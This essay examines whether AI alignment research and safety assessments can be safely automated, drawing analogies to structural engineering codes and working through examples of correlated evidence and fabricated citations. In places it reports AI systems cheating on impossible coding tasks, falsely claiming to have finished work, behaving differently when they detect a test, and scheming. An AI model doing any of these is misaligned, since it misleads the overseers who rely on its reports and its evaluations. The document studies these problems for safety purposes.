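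New tasks, even secret ones, also can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to include. Secrecy wouldn't have helped the Millennium Bridge's designers either, because their analyses left out the crowd's sideways push. Chen and colleagues chose held-out benchmarks that test the same kind of fault as the visible ones, so a model that passes may still deceive people for some other reason. They didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive further training, and they treat all their measures as stand-ins for behaviour in real use.

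### Choosing questions because they have a score

Wen and colleagues argue that agents should take over well-defined problems so that people can spend more time on vague and risky ones. Agents were cheaper in the August study, at about $4 an hour excluding the training hardware, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Outsiders can also check a measured result more easily than an agent's opinion, because anyone with the trained model can run a new test on it.

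Anthropic adds that progress on weak-to-strong training could eventually help with problems that have no clear score, by helping to train agents that judge such work well. But the researchers could calculate a score in that study only because they already had the correct labels. People supervising a system that knows more than they do won't have those labels, so they will have to rely on the method without being able to calculate how much of the gap it recovered.

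The main objection is that people will treat the number as the goal. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) points out that an average can rise while something important gets worse. Suppose a model correctly answers 72 of 90 easy questions and 5 of 10 hard ones. A change that raises the easy total to 81 and reduces the hard total to zero improves the overall score from 77 to 81. If the hard questions are the dangerous cases, the model has become less safe.

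Agents don't seem to raise this objection themselves. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), reporting several measures, explaining why each mattered and having people check the work between runs all reduced the problem, but the agent never questioned the measure it had to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the related point that drawing conclusions about alignment from work on stand-in measures is hard to supervise.

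In both Anthropic studies, people chose the measure, and Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck. Agents may not be much help with that yet. When Li and colleagues had an agent design a benchmark without human direction, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between good models. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on a benchmark the agent designed from a one-sentence brief, and 65.9 on one it designed from a detailed human brief and selected sources. The unaided result comes from a single run, and a difficult benchmark isn't necessarily useful, although AI judges also checked the designs for validity.

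A preference for measurable questions could also skew which failures get attention. Rare or new failures have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, which makes each measurement slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

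These are good reasons to limit what a score can justify, but the agents' work is still useful if it reduces a known failure, even if others remain. Developers can let agents search against several benchmarks, as the August study did, and have someone else periodically test the results on new tasks. If the benchmark score keeps rising but performance on new tasks doesn't, they should stop the search and improve the benchmark.

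## Safety assessments that cannot be tested before use

Chen and colleagues scored their agents on ten faults that a computer could count. Before a developer releases a new AI system, someone has to answer the broader question of how likely the system is to do serious harm once people depend on it. No benchmark settles this, so a safety assessment has to combine many partial results, and AI systems now produce some of them.

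Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) that such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

### A chain of assessments

In one plan, today's research agents help people study the next AI system. If the safety assessment is good enough, the developer releases that system, which then helps to study the one after it. People do a smaller share of the work each time. The assessment is a probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). This probability has to be calibrated. If assessors give many systems a 1% risk of scheming, about one in a hundred of them should turn out to be scheming.

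Each assessment in a long series must be very reliable. If each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations, with one assessment per generation, is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Researchers can't put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on indirect evidence. They may test whether the system answers honestly in staged situations, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or study a weaker model that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much each result reveals about the new system in real use.

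Experts have no agreed way to mark that decision right or wrong. This alone needn't be a problem, since people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about questions on which people tend to be wrong in the same direction. One of their examples is the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed in because they thought light needed a substance to travel through. If the people who train a research agent have a bias like this, they will reward answers that reflect it, and reviewers with the same bias will approve the agent's work.

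Physicists were wrong about the aether for decades, but the mistake did little harm before experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to give it up. A mistaken safety assessment may lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" because trying something and seeing what happens is itself dangerous.

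This part of the argument applies mainly to future systems that could do irreversible harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions tend to appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. A developer can also release a system to a few users first, which would expose common faults. But a small release would miss a danger that appears only at scale, just as a small crowd would not have revealed the Millennium Bridge's sway.

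### Why AI errors could be harder to find

People make mistakes in safety research too, so the case against automating it depends on whether AI errors are harder to spot than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think they are.

Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training removes 70 of those 80 but none of the other 20. Reviewers now notice only 10 of the remaining 30 errors. The share they notice has dropped from 80% to 33%, although the work is better. The number of errors that get past review is still 20. It would rise only if training also created new hidden errors, for example by rewarding persuasive claims that nobody can check.

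Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might put its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who reads the paper but not the file names would miss this.

Agents built from the same model are likely to make more correlated errors than different people do. They also produce so much research that reviewers have less time for each study, and it becomes hard to trace which studies depend on which others. Finally, a method for controlling a very capable system might rest on an argument that no person can follow.

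The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Researchers have measured correlated errors in language models, and the number of papers has clearly grown, but the other reasons are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. But the testers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many errors people miss.

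One reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asked whether its model of research allows for many interacting groups. Having many groups would help if they made different assumptions, because an outside researcher might notice a flaw that everyone at one company had overlooked. But the outsider would need to see the evidence, and developers don't always publish it.

### Ten studies with one shared method

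People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of studies even when each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Suppose a safe system passes each study 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. A pass is then three times as likely if the system is safe, so each study favours safety by three to one. If the studies are independent, these ratios multiply, and ten passes favour safety by

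3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the method all ten studies share can't detect an unsafe system. In that case, an unsafe system passes as often as a safe one. An unsafe system's chance of passing all ten studies, as a fraction of a safe system's chance, is

0.95 × (1/59,049) + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05002

The first term covers the case where the method works, and the second covers the case where it doesn't. Ten passes therefore favour safety by 1/0.05002, or about 20 to 1.

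If someone thought beforehand that the system had a 10% chance of being unsafe, ten independent passes would reduce this to about 1 in 530,000. With the possible shared flaw, it would still be about 1 in 180. More studies of the same type don't help much:

| Studies passed | Odds for safety if independent | Odds with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
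| 5 | 243 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Two checkers face the same limit when their errors are correlated. Using a different method adds much more evidence than repeating the first. If five of the ten studies used a second method, with its own separate 5% chance of missing unsafe systems, ten passes would favour safety by about 18.5 × 18.5, or 340 to 1.

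The result depends almost entirely on the 5%. At 1% the odds would be about 100 to 1, and at 20% about 5 to 1. None of the ten studies measures this percentage, so someone has to judge it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to judge such questions badly.

Shared assumptions can also be hard to find. Tossing two coins produces three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts reveals nothing about either of the others, but any two determine the third. Research papers can depend on one another in the same way, so someone who compares them two at a time may see no connection. A developer could simplify the problem by basing the assessment on a few key studies, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the developer would then have to trust the judgement of whoever picked those studies, possibly another agent.

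### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a more hopeful view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. For some research, they only have to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and often they never agree.

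Much alignment research is ordinary science, and in some ways unusually easy. Experimenters can look inside a model, change it and repeat a test at computer speed, while neuroscientists have very limited access to a living brain. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate this work first, along with anything that formal methods can check, and then use the AI agents to find better ways of judging conceptual research.

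Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Physicists who work in other areas would judge the system's answers, perhaps by listening to two AI systems argue opposite sides. The published results would show whether the physicists had reached the right conclusion. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed.

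Experiments like these test the method that the ten studies share. If the experiments reduced the chance that the method misses unsafe systems from 5% to 1%, the odds for safety would rise from 20:1 to about 100:1, which no number of extra studies with the old method could achieve.

Carlsmith also recommends looking at how a piece of work was produced. An employer who reviews code may catch accidental bugs but miss ones an employee has hidden on purpose, so evidence that the employee is honest makes the review more reliable. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system than for a human employee.

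Carlsmith doesn't think success is assured. Someone still has to combine the evidence into an overall judgement, and developers who rely on a flawed judgement may not get a second try. Bowkis and colleagues recommend some similar experiments but are more doubtful that good performance on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them. They point out that nobody can measure this directly, because doing so would require the missing answers. They also note that debate between AI systems suits claims that break down into parts which together prove the whole. A safety assessment breaks down into correlated probabilities, so people could judge every part correctly and still combine them wrongly.

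The line between ordinary and conceptual research is also less clear than Carlsmith's plan requires. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader described trying to find out how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and getting very different numbers. To choose between such numbers, a scientist has to think about what each experiment measured. Agents that automate ordinary science will make many choices like this, so people can't check all of their work by experiment either.

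### What a passed test assumes

Irving and colleagues argue in *Automation collapse* that developers save less human work than it seems if they try to avoid these judgements by letting AI systems invent a safety method and then testing whether it works. If people only test a method that an AI system wrote, they need an argument that passing those tests means the method is safe. That argument has to be as good as the safety argument they would need for a method they wrote themselves. The automated approach may still be faster, but it deserves the same scrutiny.

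Surviving a load test is good evidence that a structure is safe only if the test resembled the real load and didn't damage the structure, and the test itself can't establish either condition.

Developers could instead have people check the AI system's own reasoning and the experiments it designs. Irving and colleagues think this might work if developers decide beforehand what counts as good evidence and who will do the checking. One reader added that people would still need a reason to believe that they accept only good arguments, especially if the arguments are unlike any they have seen before.

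A test can also be unfair to the system. Suppose an agent searches through thousands of rewordings of a harmless request and finds one that produces a harmful answer. The fault is real, but it may not show that the model intends harm. This distinction is reasonable, but a developer could also use it to dismiss bad results as unrealistic, much as the designers in Hartford dismissed the sagging roof.

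Irving and colleagues suggest looking for ways to automate less, so that people design more of the process and can analyse it more easily. The discussion of *Automation collapse* acknowledges that this is hard to try out, because nobody yet has a well-developed argument that people can recognise correct automated safety work.

### Structures that nobody can test whole

Engineers can't test everything before use either. They can't fill a reservoir to twice its depth to test the dam, or subject a new tower to the worst storm of the century. Instead, they rely on loads specified in design codes, factors of safety and tests of components.

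The loads in design codes come from records of what structures have to withstand. European codes, for example, use measurements from weather stations to estimate the snow load that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance that snow exceeds this load at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Designers therefore usually multiply the load by 1.5.

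Engineers also reduce the assumed strength of the materials. Builders make small samples from the concrete they pour and crush them to measure its strength. Engineers start with a strength that about 95% of samples should exceed, then typically divide it by 1.5. Code committees chose factors like these partly so that new structures would be about as safe as older ones that had performed well. A factor of safety therefore depends on a long record of similar structures, including those that failed.

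Component tests work because engineers can use mechanics to calculate the force on a joint in the whole structure, then build a copy of the joint and load it until it breaks. Norwegian Contractors did this with eight sections of the Sleipner wall. The result applies to the real structure if the copy is similar enough. The small beams behind the American shear formula, for example, weren't similar enough to the thick slab in Toronto.

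None of this protects a structure from a load missing from the records, as the Millennium Bridge showed. But when a code turns out to be wrong, engineers can change it and check other structures of the same type, as Britain had to do with large-panel buildings after Ronan Point.

### Looking for something similar in AI

A benchmark, like a load set by a design code, places the same demand on every system. But engineers base floor loads on what people put on floors, whereas researchers often invent benchmark questions without knowing how often similar ones will come up in use. Developers could estimate this from records of real conversations. A popular AI system answers more questions in a day than there are bridges in the world, so developers may have better statistics on common faults, such as invented facts, than engineers do.

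There is no such record for a disaster that has never happened. If 10,000 similar floors have stood without a failure, the chance of each one failing is probably below 0.03%, because at that rate a record this good would occur only about 5% of the time. After ten AI systems without a disaster, the same reasoning shows only that the chance of disaster is probably below 26% per system, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Even that assumes that the next system resembles the last ten.

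A record of how AI systems fail may not stay useful for long, because AI systems change much faster than concrete does. Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 language models released between July 2024 and September 2026 in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. By the end of that period, 22 of the original effects had largely disappeared, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures that newer models no longer make. This is good for users, but it means that such a record goes out of date within a year or two. One of the three effects that grew was AI judges' preference for their own work, which is a bad sign for plans in which AI systems assess one another.

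A factor of safety also needs a scale. A beam that holds 80 tonnes will hold 50, so engineers can confirm a margin by testing it above the expected load. A model that refuses a very harmful request may still agree to a milder one, or to the same one in different words. Developers can test a system against stronger attacks than they expect, but they can't say it has a factor of safety of 1.5, because nobody knows how to measure the difficulty of every request on one scale.

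Component tests carry over poorly to AI for a similar reason. Researchers can test a safety method on a weaker model, or test one behaviour at a time, but they have no equivalent of mechanics for predicting from the results how the full system will behave. Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on models less capable than people may stop working on more capable ones. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a bridge carries a test load as it would carry the same load of traffic.

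The closest equivalent to engineering practice may be a map of how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian networks, diagrams that attach probabilities to each claim and to the links between claims. A network would show the 5% in the earlier example, so critics could dispute it. It wouldn't provide the right number, because nobody has a long record of similar systems from which to estimate it.

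### Errors that stay in use

When a roof falls, the fault is obvious, but a false statement in a paper can stay in use for years. Invented references can help measure how long such errors last, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Their software checked 97.1 million references in medical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. It found 4,046 references to papers that don't exist, in 2,810 articles. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those articles.

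Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Many of the articles were so new that publishers had had little time to correct them, but they had already passed peer review. The analysis found the invented references by looking them up, which journals could have done before publication.

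The true number is probably higher. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were fake, but not how many fakes they missed. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. That audit also covered about 2.5 million papers, but it included preprints and used a different method, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Yin likewise found that journals and preprint servers catch only a fraction of the fake references.

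A paper's conclusion can still be true if one of its references is invented, but invented references are more worrying when there are many of them or when other research builds on the paper. In one article, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were fake. Topaz said in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) that review articles, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines, had 16.7 fake references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles.

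*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* traces an older kind of fabrication, articles from paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research for sale. One review cited at least five of these articles, and a US federal rule cited that review in January 2023 when it added uterine cancer to the list of illnesses linked to the World Trade Center attack. The citation doesn't show that the rule was wrong or depended on the fake studies. Topaz's team didn't follow any patients, so it couldn't say whether the invented references had harmed anyone, whereas investigators of a structural collapse usually know at least what the damage was. The team also couldn't establish how many of the references came from AI.

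Topaz began the project after a chatbot added a fake reference to a commentary it was helping to polish. Topaz studies AI, knew about the risk and had checked the references, but missed the fake one, which a journal editor found. Topaz now wants publishers to check every reference automatically before peer review, and says the technology exists but publishers would have to pay for it and change how they work. The problem may also shrink as models improve, though that won't correct papers already in print. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references in a 2023 experiment, and when Queen and Zou repeated it, recent models rarely invented any.

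A fake reference is one of the easiest research errors to confirm, but nobody can look up whether a safety assessment was wrong to treat ten studies as independent. If the situation that all ten studies missed never arises, the assessment will appear to have been right. Developers may then use the same method for the next system with more confidence, like the engineer in Lawrence's account who repeated one mistake throughout a successful career.
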